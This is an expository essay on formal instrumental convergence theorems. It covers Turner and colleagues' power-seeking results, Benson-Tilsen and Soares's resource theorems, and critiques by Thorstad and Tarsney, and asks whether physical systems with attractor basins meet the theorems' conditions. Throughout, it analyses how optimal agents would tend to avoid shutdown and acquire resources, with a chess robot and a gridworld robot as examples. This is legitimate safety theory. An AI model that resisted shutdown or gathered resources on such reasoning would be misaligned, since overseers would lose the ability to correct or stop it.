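# Symmetry, option-embedding and resource conditions in instrumental convergence theorems, and whether physical systems with attractor basins meet them

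## What the theorems claim and what has to be checked

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as staying operational or holding resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. It comes from writing on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, where it supports the worry that a machine with a harmless goal might still resist shutdown. Since 2016 several researchers have proved formal versions of the claim, each of which holds only in certain kinds of environment.

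Many physical systems reliably bring some part of the world to a particular outcome. A thermostat holds a room near twenty degrees. A tree grows back towards full size even after someone cuts it off at the trunk (Flint, 2020, *The ground of optimization*). The theorems imply that such a system will tend to keep its options open or gather resources only if it meets their conditions, which a reader can check one at a time.

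The informal claim is older than the theorems. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the thesis its name and its standard wording, which is that certain instrumental values raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The situation matters as much as the goal. Bostrom mentions cases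 in which gathering resources may not help, such as an agent that lacks the technology to acquire them easily, or a latecomer whose rivals already hold everything within reach.

### Decision problems

To prove anything of this sort one needs an exact description of what an agent can do. The usual one is a decision problem: a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for how each action moves the agent from state to state, with the goal left open. (The formal name is a Markov decision process without a reward function.)

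*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a small example that is enough to explain the terms. A robot at a junction can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down for good, and it can never return to the junction. Each room has a doorway and two inner spots. In the right room, the robot can stay at either spot or walk between them. In the left room, it can stay at only one spot and has to step back from the other. That makes eight states: the junction, two doorways, four inner spots and shutdown.

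An action is a move the robot can make in a state, such as going right at the junction. A policy assigns an action to each of the eight states, such as going right at the junction, walking to the upper spot from the doorway, and staying at the upper spot. A reward function represents the robot's goal by giving each state a number, so two robots with different goals have the same map with different numbers on it. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy scores higher on that function.

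How to add up rewards over time is a separate choice. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 3 at the left doorway, which it passes through only once, 1 for each step it spends at an inner spot of the right room, and 0 in every other state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. Counted from the junction, going left is worth 3γ and going right is worth γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 these are 1.5 and 0.5, so the robot does best by going left. At γ = 0.9 they are 2.7 and 8.1, so it does best by going right. The two are equal at γ = 0.75. Average reward is the limiting case as γ approaches 1. It counts only the long-run reward per step, which is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and ignores anything the robot collects on the way.

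### Two families of theorem

The first family of theorems relies on symmetry. Turner and colleagues compare two actions, such as going left and going right. Their copy condition requires that, after some pairs of state labels are swapped, everything the robot could do after going left is among the things it could do after going right. The junction meets this condition because the right room offers everything the left room does, plus a second place to stay. If no other route leads into either room, then at every discount rate, at least as many goals favour going right as favour going left. The goals counted are all those made by rearranging one reward function's values over the states, and the result holds for any reward function.

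"Most goals" in these theorems always means a count of this kind. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a goal that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each inner spot on the left and 1 to each on the right, so the robot does best to shut down. Swapping the numbers for shutdown and one right-hand spot makes a patient robot go right instead. Turner and colleagues also define POWER, which measures how well an agent in a given state could do on average over a range of goals. If each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and an inner spot of the right room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

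The paper also proves a second result, for agents that maximize average reward. Its conditions hold in more environments because it compares only the states and cycles where an agent can settle. It implies that, for any given place to settle, most goals favour ending up somewhere else, as long as there are at least two other places to settle. The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man. If "game over" is treated as a state with no exit, most reward functions on the game's states make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

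The second family of theorems relies on resource conditions. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a world of separate regions. Each region changes only according to its own state and what the agent does there, and the total value is the sum of the regions' values. The regions are linked only by a stock of resources that the agent can use in any of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what the agent will do in a region it doesn't care about. Suppose it cares about a city but not about a desert, where solar panels take energy to build but later return more than they took. If the agent can spare the initial energy, and the surplus lets it do something in the city that it values more than anything it could do without outside resources, then every optimal strategy draws on the desert. If the surplus is of no use in the city, at least one optimal strategy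 still draws on the desert, though others may leave it alone. Mild concern for the desert does not protect it if the gain in the city is larger than the difference in value, to the agent, between the desert's best and worst conditions.

This second argument applies individually to each goal that fits its premises, so it doesn't involve counting goals, but it depends on much more specific assumptions about the world.

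### Configurations, attractors and basins

Mathematicians describe the thermostat and the tree in a different vocabulary, that of dynamical systems. A simple example is a ball rolling with some friction on a track that has two dips and a low ridge between them. The system's configuration space is the set of all arrangements it can be in. Each arrangement includes the ball's speed as well as its position, because position alone doesn't determine where the ball goes next. A trajectory is the path the system follows through configuration space from a given start. A ball released from rest on the left of the ridge rocks back and forth and stops at the bottom of the left dip.

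The ball at rest in that dip is an attractor, a set of configurations that the system moves into and then does not leave by itself. The basin of attraction is the set of configurations from which the system moves to that attractor. The right dip also has an attractor and a basin. A ball that starts on the left with enough speed will cross the ridge and settle on the right, so the border between the two basins depends on speed as well as position. A swinging pendulum, the example in the Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021), has one attractor, at the lowest point, and practically every starting configuration is in its basin.

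A system "moves to" a set if, for every neighbourhood of the set, however small, its trajectory stays inside that neighbourhood from some step onwards. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a set of lecture notes on dynamics, defines the basin of the set as all the starting points from which this happens. The system may therefore approach its attractor forever without reaching it. Flint's term "optimizing system" also requires that the basin be broad compared with the target set and that the system still move to the target set when something disturbs it on the way.

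The ball has configurations and trajectories but no actions, so there are no policies to compare. Neither family of theorems applies until someone specifies actions for it to choose between.

### Sufficient conditions

Turner and colleagues state that the conditions they proved are sufficient, meaning that the conclusion holds wherever the condition does. The conclusion could still hold where the condition fails, unless the condition were also necessary. A failed check is therefore not evidence that an environment does not favour keeping options open.

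A small case shows the mistake. An agent that maximizes average reward has to choose between two doors. Behind the left door, a coin toss sends it permanently to A or B. Behind the right door, it can choose to go permanently to C, D, E or F. No relabelling turns a coin toss into a certain outcome, so the copy condition fails and nothing follows from the theorem. Most goals still favour the right door. If the six end points have six different rewards, the left door is worth the average of A and B, which can beat the best of the other four only if the largest reward is at A or B. The largest reward is there in a third of the possible ways to assign the rewards, so the right door wins in at least two thirds of them.

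A more general theorem covers this case. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works with decision trees and lets the agent randomize. Behind the right door, the agent could toss its own coin to choose between C and D, which matches what the left door offers except for the labels on the outcomes. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then at least as likely to choose the right door. He thinks the earlier theorems give only limited support to the general thesis because they assume so much about goals and environments. But he also proves that many pairs of options can't be ranked by power, in any sense of power that agents would favour under most goals, unless one knows something about the agent's final goals. So in an environment that fails the conditions, agents may still tend to keep their options open, or they may have no particular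 tendency, and it takes another argument to find out which.

The same caution applies to the resource theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that independent regions are not entirely realistic, since physics has no built-in boundaries. For example, smoke from one valley can drift into the next. An agent there may still have good reason to cut down the forest, but this proof no longer shows that it does.

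A successful check establishes a fact about the environment. Predicting how a particular system will behave also requires saying what its goals are likely to be and how well it pursues them. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue it. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The theorems concern optimal policies and give every shuffled version of a goal the same weight, whereas designers usually try to specify a good goal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

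### The order of the checks

The first step is to list the options, meaning everything the agent could go on to do after each action available at the choice in question. For a ball in a valley, this step can't be completed unless one can say what the alternatives are.

The next check is whether one action's options contain a copy of another's. If no copy holds at every discount rate, there may still be one among the places where the agent can settle, which is enough for the result on average reward.

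The next step is to decide what counts as a state. This has to come after finding a candidate copy, because one needs the copy to see which distinctions matter. For example, Thorstad replaces the robot's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the robot can roam freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of either room, and by the same theorem most goals now favour entering it. But if its states differ only in some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, a robot in Dreamland is effectively off. Modelling "off" as many states instead of one can therefore change whether most goals favour shutdown.

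The last step is to check the resource conditions, which concern whether the world divides into regions that affect one another only through the agent's stock, whether the regions' values add up, whether some region yields a surplus, and whether the agent can use that surplus for anything it wants elsewhere. An environment that contains no copy can still meet these conditions, so a failed search at the second step is no reason to stop.

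## Checking whether one set of options contains a copy of another

The copy condition holds if swapping some state labels turns one list of the agent's options into part of another. Turner and colleagues use it to derive proposition 6.6, which compares states, such as two places where the robot might stand, and proposition 6.9, which compares actions, such as going left and going right. Checking the condition involves writing out both lists, removing the options that no goal makes strictly best, looking for a swap that works, and seeing whether the larger list has any useful options outside the copy.

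### Writing out the options

Each entry in the lists is a visit distribution, which records how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. The first step counts as 1, the second as γ, the third as γ² and so on. If the robot stays in one state forever, that state gets 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) and every other state gets 0. The values for all the states add up to 1/(1 − γ) under any policy, because the robot is in exactly one state at each step.

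The option set of a state contains every visit distribution that some policy can produce from that state. A policy's value for a given goal is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the time the policy spends there. Two policies with the same visit distribution therefore have the same value for every goal, so the set needs only one entry for both.

Short names help with the eight-state example. J is the junction, DL and DR are the left and right doorways, and Off is the shutdown state. L1 is the left-hand spot where the robot can stay, L2 is the one it has to step back from, and R1 and R2 are the two right-hand spots. From each doorway it can step to either spot in that room. These are the option sets of Off, L1 and R1:

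| Starting state | What the robot does | Discounted time in each state | At γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | stays | Off: 1/(1 − γ) | Off: 2 |
| L1 | stays | L1: 1/(1 − γ) | L1: 2 |
| L1 | alternates with L2 | L1: 1/(1 − γ²), L2: γ/(1 − γ²) | L1: 4/3, L2: 2/3 |
| R1 | stays | R1: 1/(1 − γ) | R1: 2 |
| R1 | alternates with R2 | R1: 1/(1 − γ²), R2: γ/(1 − γ²) | R1: 4/3, R2: 2/3 |
| R1 | crosses to R2 and stays | R1: 1, R2: γ/(1 − γ) | R1: 1, R2: 1 |

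An option set includes everything that some policy could achieve, even if the agent would never find that policy. Turner and colleagues give the example of a state with an astronomical number of actions, of which one leads to a first outcome, one to a second, and all the others to a third. Under the propositions, all three outcomes count as options, although an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly find only the third.

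### Finding the copy

An entry matters only if some goal makes it strictly better than every other entry in the same option set. No goal does this for alternating between R1 and R2, because the reward from alternating is always between the rewards from staying at R1 and staying at R2. A robot that gets more reward at R1 should stay there, and one that gets more at R2 should cross over and stay. In the left room, alternating does matter because it is the only way to spend any time at L2.

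The relabelling may only swap pairs of states and must leave the rest unchanged. Here it swaps L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, so staying at L1 becomes staying at R1, and alternating between L1 and L2 becomes alternating between R1 and R2. Both of the resulting options are in R1's option set, so that set contains a copy of L1's. Similarly, swapping Off with L1 shows that L1's option set contains a copy of Off's, and swapping Off with R1 shows the same for R1.

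Proposition 6.6 allows one to drop entries from the smaller set before looking for the copy, but not from the larger one. If alternating were missing from the R1 list, the second L1 entry would have no counterpart, and the check would fail even though the full list contains the copy.

The table also shows that no copy exists in the other direction. A swap changes which states the robot spends its time in, but not the amounts of time. Crossing to R2 and staying there gives the amounts 1 and 1 at γ = 1/2, and no entry for L1 has those amounts.

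Crossing to R2 and staying there is the best plan for any goal that gives R2 more reward than R1, and the copy doesn't use it. This makes the result strict, in a sense that depends on how one counts goals.

### POWER in the example

To calculate the POWER of a state s, let V be the value of the best policy from s for a given goal, and let R(s) be that goal's reward at s itself. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of V − R(s) over the range of goals.

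The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already at s and can't change that. The factor in front turns a total that would grow without limit as γ approaches 1 into an average reward per step.

When rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, Off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and R1 has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Let x be the reward at L1 and y the reward at L2. From L1, staying is worth x per step. Alternating between L1 and L2 is worth (y + γx)/(1 + γ), since the robot is at L2 on the next step and back at L1 on the one after. The better plan is worth (m + γx)/(1 + γ), where m is the larger of x and y. On average m is 2/3 and x is 1/2, so the POWER of L1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

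At γ = 1/2, the POWER of Off is 0.50, that of L1 is 0.61 and that of R1 is 0.67. The gap between L1 and R1 depends on γ. As γ approaches 0, the POWER of L1 approaches that of R1, because only the next step counts and the robot can be at either spot in its room on that step. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of L1 falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, because the robot can spend only half its time at L2 even when L2 has a higher reward than L1.

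Turner and colleagues also prove that if two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. For a very patient agent (γ near 1), this difference is close to zero, so a single step changes the agent's POWER noticeably only if it can't be sure of reversing it in the next step.

All these figures depend on the range of goals considered. If the only goal considered rewards Off and nothing else, Off has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0. A claim that R1 gives the agent more power in general has to cover other ranges of goals too.

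### Counting goals as votes

Turner and colleagues compare L1 and R1 across all the goals made by rearranging one goal's rewards over the states, a collection called the orbit of that goal. If the eight states have eight different rewards, the orbit contains 40,320 goals. They count the goals under which R1 has more POWER and the goals under which L1 has more, leaving out ties. "Most goals favour R1" means that R1's count is at least as high as L1's in every orbit. The same definition works for a range of goals at once, by permuting the states in the same way for all of them.

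"At least as many" is weaker than the word "most" suggests, because it allows ties. A goal that gives a reward of 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of eight goals, one for each state. L1 is the better choice under two of them, the goals that reward L1 and L2. R1 is the better choice under the two that reward R1 and R2. The other four favor neither, so L1 and R1 are tied.

A strict result means only that, in some orbits, R1 beats L1 on more goals than L1 beats R1. One such orbit contains the goals that give −1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. A robot starting at L1 can't avoid a penalty at L1, because it has to come back even if it steps away. A robot starting at R1 can avoid a penalty at either spot in its room. R1 therefore beats L1 on one of the eight goals in this orbit, and they tie on the other seven.

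When rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. A result that holds for most of the orbit must then hold for that member, which is why L1 never has more POWER than R1 in the calculation above.

### Why the larger set cannot lose

The proof pairs each goal for which L1 is better with a different goal for which R1 is better. For example, suppose γ = 1/2 and a goal gives rewards of 2 at L1, 6 at L2, 3 at R1 and 4 at R2. By the formulas above, the most the robot can get per step is about 4.67 from L1 and 4 from R1, so L1 is better. Swapping the rewards of L1 and R1, and those of L2 and R2, changes these values to about 3.67 from L1 and 6 from R1, so R1 is better under the swapped goal.

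This happens with every goal that votes for L1, for two reasons. Whatever the robot could achieve from L1 under the original goal, it can achieve from R1 under the swapped goal, because the option set of R1 contains the copy. R1 after the swap is therefore worth at least as much as L1 before it (6 against 4.67). And since doing the swap twice restores the original goal, the same reasoning works in reverse: L1 after the swap is worth at most as much as R1 before it (3.67 against 4). If the original goal votes for L1, the four values must come in this order:

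L1 after the swap ≤ R1 before < L1 before ≤ R1 after the swap.

The swapped goal therefore counts in favor of R1. Different goals have different swapped versions, so at least as many goals count in favor of R1 as in favor of L1.

The second reason is also why the condition allows only swaps of pairs. A relabelling that cycled three states would not restore the original goal when applied twice, so this proof would fail.

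### From states to actions

Proposition 6.9 covers the robot's choice of action at the junction, J. The two lists now contain the visit distributions from J of all policies that go left and of all policies that go right. The left list has four because the robot can go to L1 and stay, go to L1 and alternate, go to L2 and then settle at L1, or go to L2 and alternate. The right list has six because the robot can start at either spot and then stay, cross over for good, or alternate.

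The swap now also has to exchange DL with DR. All four entries on the left then have counterparts on the right, where two entries are left over. One is to go to R2 and stay there, which is strictly best for some goals. The other is to go to R1 first and then settle at R2, which is never strictly best because going straight to the better spot is always at least as good. The result is still strict, because only one leftover entry has to be strictly best for some goal.

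The proposition draws two conclusions from the copy, each with its own side condition about which states the robot can reach:

- For most goals, going right leads to at least as much POWER as going left. This requires that the robot can't return to J after going left. The left-hand list contains only policies that go left whenever they are at J, so if the robot could come back, the list would leave out what it could do by choosing differently the second time.
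- Going right is optimal for at least as many goals as going left. This requires that no third action at J leads to any state that the robot could reach by going left or right. (An action with exactly the same effects as one of the two doesn't count as a third.) To be optimal, going right has to beat every other action as well as going left. If a third action also led into one of the rooms, the swap would change the value of that action too, and the pairing of goals could fail.

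Both side conditions hold at the junction. The robot can't return to it, and the only other action leads to Off, which is in neither room.

Comparing states is not enough to compare actions. L1 offers a copy of what Off offers, so proposition 6.6 applies to those two states, but proposition 6.9 does not apply to the choice between going left and shutting down. A robot that shuts down spends every later step in one state, while a robot that goes left first has to pass through DL, where it can't stay, so no swap of labels turns one path into the other.

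Restating the theorem, Thorstad infers that most goals favour going left over shutting down at any discount rate. Goals that penalize a single state are a counterexample. A penalty at DL or L1 makes shutting down better than going left, a penalty at Off makes going left better, and a penalty anywhere else leaves the two equally good. So at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, two of these goals favour shutting down and only one favours going left. Turner and colleagues base their conclusion about shutdown on a separate theorem about average reward, which does not depend on the states the robot passes through on the way.

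An action can also lead to more POWER without being optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example with a very patient agent and independent, uniformly distributed rewards. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, gave an informal version in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. In his example, a person can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and could spend a step upgrading the teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade gives the person slightly more power, but it delays every other trip by a step, so it wastes time for most destinations and the copy condition fails.

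### How demanding the condition is

Everyday examples seem to meet the condition easily. On AXRP, Turner imagined someone who needs things from the grocery store and can phone a friend, either to ask for a lift or to say "I hate you, get out of my life". Asking politely keeps more options open, because this person can then do everything they could do after the insult and can also get a lift.

An exact copy requires more than this, because the time spent in each state has to match at every discount rate. Adding two corridor squares between the junction and the right doorway breaks the copy, because the robot now arrives two steps later, even though the right room still offers everything the left room does and more. The conclusion can fail too. Among goals that penalize a single state, three favour going left (a penalty at either corridor square or at DR) and two favour going right (a penalty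 at DL or L1).

One set of options may also fail to contain a copy of another if the agent can return to its starting state. Turner and colleagues suggest that proposition 6.9 gives a robot in a room with a vase a reason not to break the vase right away, since breaking it leaves fewer options. Suppose the robot can walk back to the square where it made the choice. If the vase is intact, this returns the robot to its original state, which the swap must leave unchanged because every policy on both lists starts there. If the vase is broken, the same square is a new state that needs a partner, and the intact room has one state too few to provide it. The informal argument for sparing the vase may still be sound, but the proposition doesn't prove it unless the model rules out such returns.

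Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as "hard-to-satisfy". On the AXRP podcast, Turner called the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement" and said their theorem for agents that maximize average reward is much easier to apply. A modeller who finds an exact copy in a realistic environment should therefore check whether it comes from the environment or from simplifications in the model.

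### Permuted goals and actual agents

Even where the condition holds, the result is about a collection of goals, and any actual agent has only one of them. Thorstad bases an objection on this. His example is the shutdown-seeking robot, which assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each left-hand spot, 1 to each right-hand spot and 0 elsewhere. A single exchange of values can send the robot into either room.

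There are 1,680 ways to distribute these eight numbers over the states. For a robot that cares only about average reward, just 321 of them make shutdown the single best choice. The robot in the example has one of those 321 goals, so it will shut down. It maximizes its own values, not rearranged versions of them, so Thorstad calls facts about the rearrangements "motivationally inert".

He considers a more charitable reading, in which the count describes what was likely to happen by chance. If the robot could easily have ended up with any of the other arrangements, a slightly different design or training process would probably have produced a robot that avoids shutdown. Anyone who builds many such robots should then expect most of them to avoid it.

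Thorstad replies with an analogy. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had the swapped values. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, at −150 and −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them rank some crime above helping, compared with one of two before. Yet the longer list hardly raises his chance of turning out a criminal. In his view, an intelligent agent with a reasonable capacity to learn values, trained in reasonably well-chosen environments, is in a similar position. He adds that the model can't easily settle the matter because it doesn't represent how agents acquire their values.

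This objection does not refute the theorem, which is only about how many goals favour each set, but predicting what agents will probably do takes more than that count. The proof pairs each goal that favours the smaller set with its swapped version. For a prediction, it is enough that whatever produces the agents' goals is at least as likely to produce the swapped version as the original. Giving all goals equal weight meets this condition, and so do many unequal weightings. Upbringing does not meet it in the old lady's case. Nor does a designer who wants work done in the left room, because that designer has a reason to write a goal that rewards the left room and no reason to write its mirror image.

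Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this, acknowledging that some members of an orbit may be more likely to occur in practice than others because designers try to specify good goals. But they add that it may still be hard to find a goal that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Whether designers can do so reliably is an empirical question about how agents come to have their goals, and Thorstad assumes a fairly optimistic answer in his analogy. Turner said on AXRP that the paper by itself should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world AI risk, because it deals with optimal policies and agents that can observe the whole state of their environment.

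## Turning a configuration space with basins into a decision problem

A description of a physical system by its basins doesn't list any options, so anyone checking the copy condition has to supply them.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves from a broad basin to a small target set despite disturbances. He applies this definition to whole systems, without first asking which part does the optimizing. For a team building a house, the system includes the builders, their food and the bricks.

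A ball in a valley passes the test. The basin contains every position in the valley where the ball could be placed, and the target set contains the lowest points. A push while the ball is rolling changes its path, but it still ends up at one of the lowest points. Turning the ball into a cube would stop it from rolling, so the system withstands changes to the ball's position and speed but not to its shape.

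Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target set stays the same, but the system now withstands more disturbances. For example, a capable robot can lift the ball over a barrier across the slope that would stop it if only gravity were acting. But the robot also makes the system vulnerable in new ways. Flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it, and reversing a sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

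A satellite in orbit fails the test. A small change in its speed puts it into a different orbit, and nothing brings it back. (Flint later mentions an orbiting satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into. That doesn't fit his own analysis, because a disturbed satellite does not return to its old loop.)

Basins can be easy to misjudge even in simple cases. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². He takes the basin to include every number the computer can store. But with small enough adjustments, the program has two basins, because positive estimates lead to √2 and negative ones lead to −√2. An estimate of exactly zero never moves, because the slope there is zero.

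Flint measures optimizing systems in three ways:

- Robustness is the number of ways in which one can disturb the system without changing where it tends to go, and how large those disturbances can be.
- Duality is the extent to which one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it works on. A robot moving a vase has a lot of it. A tree has none, because no part of the tree makes the rest grow.
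- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set and leave it an optimizing system. A few altered memory cells can do this to the robot, but no microscopic change will generally make a ball roll to a different place. The tree is in between, since new leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once.

### What the theorems need

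The theorems of Turner and colleagues require a finite list of states, actions to choose between and a range of goals, whereas Flint's description has a configuration space, a single law of motion and a single target set.

Goals are the easiest missing part to supply. A target set corresponds to a reward function that gives 1 to every configuration in the set and 0 to the rest, and permuting the states produces the other reward functions in its orbit. With six states and a target set of two, the orbit has 15 goals. Some of them may reward states where the system could never stay. This doesn't matter, because the theorems only count goals and don't require anything to pursue them.

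Reward functions can also express goals that target sets cannot. Flint gives the example of a person trying to make money. There is no highest bank balance, and therefore no fixed set of end points. A later review of the essay prefers utility functions because they rank configurations by degree.

To get a finite list of states, one has to divide the ball's continuous position and speed into cells, and the next cell should depend only on the current cell and the action. Cells that record only position don't work for a fast ball, but they do for a ball in thick syrup, which stops almost as soon as nothing pushes it.

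The lack of actions is the most serious gap.

### One future for each configuration

If a system has a law of motion and no actions, each configuration has exactly one future, so its option set contains a single visit distribution. There is still only one if a gust of wind sometimes moves the ball at random, because the visit distribution records average times.

Suppose one configuration's option set contains a copy of another's. Each set has only one member, so the relabelling must map one member to the other, leaving no extra option. The strict form of proposition 6.6 can't apply, because it requires an extra option that is best for some goal. Reversing the relabelling also gives a copy in the other direction. Each configuration therefore does at least as well as the other in every orbit, so they tie.

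This shows that the proposition gives no strict result. Nor can most goals favour one configuration for some other reason, because a system with one future follows it whatever the goal. Its value is therefore a weighted sum of the rewards with fixed weights, and multiplying every reward by −1 reverses every comparison. If more goals in some orbit favour one configuration over another, the reverse holds by the same margin in the orbit of the negated goals.

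For example, compare the long-run reward per step of a ball that settles in cell A with that of a ball that rocks between cells B and C forever. If each goal assigns 1 to a single cell and 0 to the rest, the rocking ball does better on the goals that reward B or C and worse on the goal that rewards A. If each goal assigns −1 instead of 1, these results reverse, so neither ball has an advantage that holds across all orbits.

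Neither Flint nor Turner and colleagues make this argument, but it follows from their definitions. Every configuration also has the same POWER when rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. POWER averages the rewards along the single future, and each reward has a mean of 1/2, so POWER is 1/2 whether the ball starts at the rim of the valley or at the bottom. The robot's shutdown state had a POWER of 1/2 for the same reason.

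The argument doesn't apply to an agent with a choice, because the agent can act differently for different goals. If it can settle in either of two cells, it gets the higher of the two rewards. Reversing the signs of the rewards doesn't simply reverse the sign of that value, because the agent then settles in the other cell.

### Six cells and two wells

A made-up example shows the effect of adding a choice. A ball in thick syrup is on a track of six cells, with wells at cells 2 and 5 and a ridge between cells 3 and 4. At each step the ball rolls one cell downhill, or stays put if it is in a well. It rolls from cells 1 and 3 to cell 2, and from cells 4 and 6 to cell 5. Each well is an attractor with a basin of three cells.

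Now suppose that there is a device at cell 3. Whenever the ball is there, the device can leave it to roll back to cell 2 or push it over the ridge to cell 4, from which it rolls to cell 5. The device can do nothing when the ball is anywhere else. With γ = 1/2, the option sets are as follows:

| Starting cell | Discounted times without the device | Discounted times with the device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 1: 1, cell 2: 1 | the same |
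| 2 | cell 2: 2 | the same |
| 3 | cell 3: 1, cell 2: 1 | either the same, or cell 3: 1, cell 4: 1/2, cell 5: 1/2 |
| 4 | cell 4: 1, cell 5: 1 | the same |
| 5 | cell 5: 2 | the same |
| 6 | cell 6: 1, cell 5: 1 | the same |

Without the device, swapping cells 1 and 3 turns each cell's option set into the other's, and the cells tie. With the device, the swap still puts a copy of cell 1's option set inside cell 3's, but cell 3 also has the option of pushing, which the copy does not include. Pushing is the best option for a goal that rewards only cell 5, so the result in favour of cell 3 is strict by proposition 6.6.

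Cell 3's option set also contains a copy of cell 4's, obtained by swapping cell 3 with cell 4 and cell 2 with cell 5. Here some goals favour the smaller set. If only cell 5 has a reward, a ball that starts at cell 4 gets there a step sooner than one that starts at cell 3. But cell 3 has more POWER if the only reward is at cell 2 or cell 4, so the goals in that orbit favour cell 3 by two to one.

When rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the POWER of cell 3 rises from 1/2 to 31/48, or about 0.65. The new value is the average of the larger of two numbers, the reward at cell 2 and the mean of the rewards at cells 4 and 5. The other five cells stay at 1/2 because a ball that starts in one of them never reaches the device.

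In the wells, the condition fails but the conclusion holds. A ball in cell 2 stays there, and no relabelling matches that with an option that starts in cell 3 and then leaves. Yet cell 3 has at least as much POWER as cell 2 for every goal, because the device can always let the ball roll to cell 2, and POWER ignores the reward at the starting cell.

The basins depend on the environment and on the fixed policy the device follows. If the device never pushes, cell 3 is in the basin of cell 2. If it always pushes, cell 3 is in the basin of cell 5, which then has four cells instead of three. The option set of cell 3 is the same in both cases because it depends only on the environment.

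One therefore can't work out the option sets by watching where a system goes. A track with no device has the same trajectories, attractors and basins as a track whose device never pushes, but only the track with the device gives a strict result.

The same applies to a very robust system. Suppose a stronger device can push the ball one cell in either direction from anywhere on the track. If it always steers towards cell 2, all six cells are in that well's basin. An observer might conclude that the system has only one possible outcome, although another policy for the same device would bring the ball to cell 5 from any starting cell.

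### Where the choice comes from

#### Treating one part as the controller

The most natural approach is to treat one part of the system, such as the device at the ridge, as the controller and list what it can do. For Flint's robot, the actions are its motor commands, and the state includes the positions of the ball and the robot's arm.

The state must exclude the robot's program. If the state includes the robot's memory, it already determines the next motor command, and each configuration again has one future. To get a choice, the modeller has to treat the command as if it could vary while everything in the state stays the same. Flint has a different purpose, and insists on including all the atoms of a computer running an optimization algorithm so that the system is complete. He also mentions work by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski on the difficulties that an agent governed by the same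 laws as its surroundings faces when it reasons about actions it will not take.

The robot's physical condition, however, should be part of the state if the question is whether most goals favour staying operational. In the six-cell example, this can be done by splitting each cell into two states, one with a working device and one with a broken device that can't push, which makes twelve states. Swapping the two versions of every cell shows that the options in cell 3 with a working device include a copy of the options there with a broken one. The working device also allows pushing, so the result is strict. In cell 1 the two versions tie, because the ball never comes near the device.

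A controller is harder to identify in a tree. DNA is a poor candidate because, as Flint points out, every cell has a copy, changing a few copies hardly affects the tree's growth, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. A modeller could still treat the direction in which each bud grows as an action, but nothing about the tree requires that choice, and a different one would give different option sets.

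#### Treating disturbances as actions

One could also treat the disturbances in Flint's definition as the actions. The agent is then whoever causes them, such as a person who reaches into the valley and moves the ball. If this person can put the ball in any of the six cells at every step, or keep it where it is, the wells no longer matter. Turner and colleagues prove that a state has the highest possible POWER if the agent can reach every state from it in one step and can stay in each of them. All six cells meet this condition, so with independent, uniformly distributed rewards each has a POWER of 6/7, the average of the highest of six draws.

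Weaker disturbances leave more of the original system intact. Suppose the person can only nudge the ball from cell 2 to cell 3, from which it rolls back. Cell 2 then has two options: the ball can stay there or alternate between cells 2 and 3. Apart from the labels, this is the same option set as that of L1, the spot in the robot's left room.

The example also shows how actions differ from disturbances. The later review calls the last part of Flint's definition redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin can't stop it from moving to the attractor. This is true if the nudges eventually stop, but a policy can repeat an action forever. A person who nudges the ball every time it reaches cell 2 will keep it in cell 3 half the time, though it never leaves the basin.

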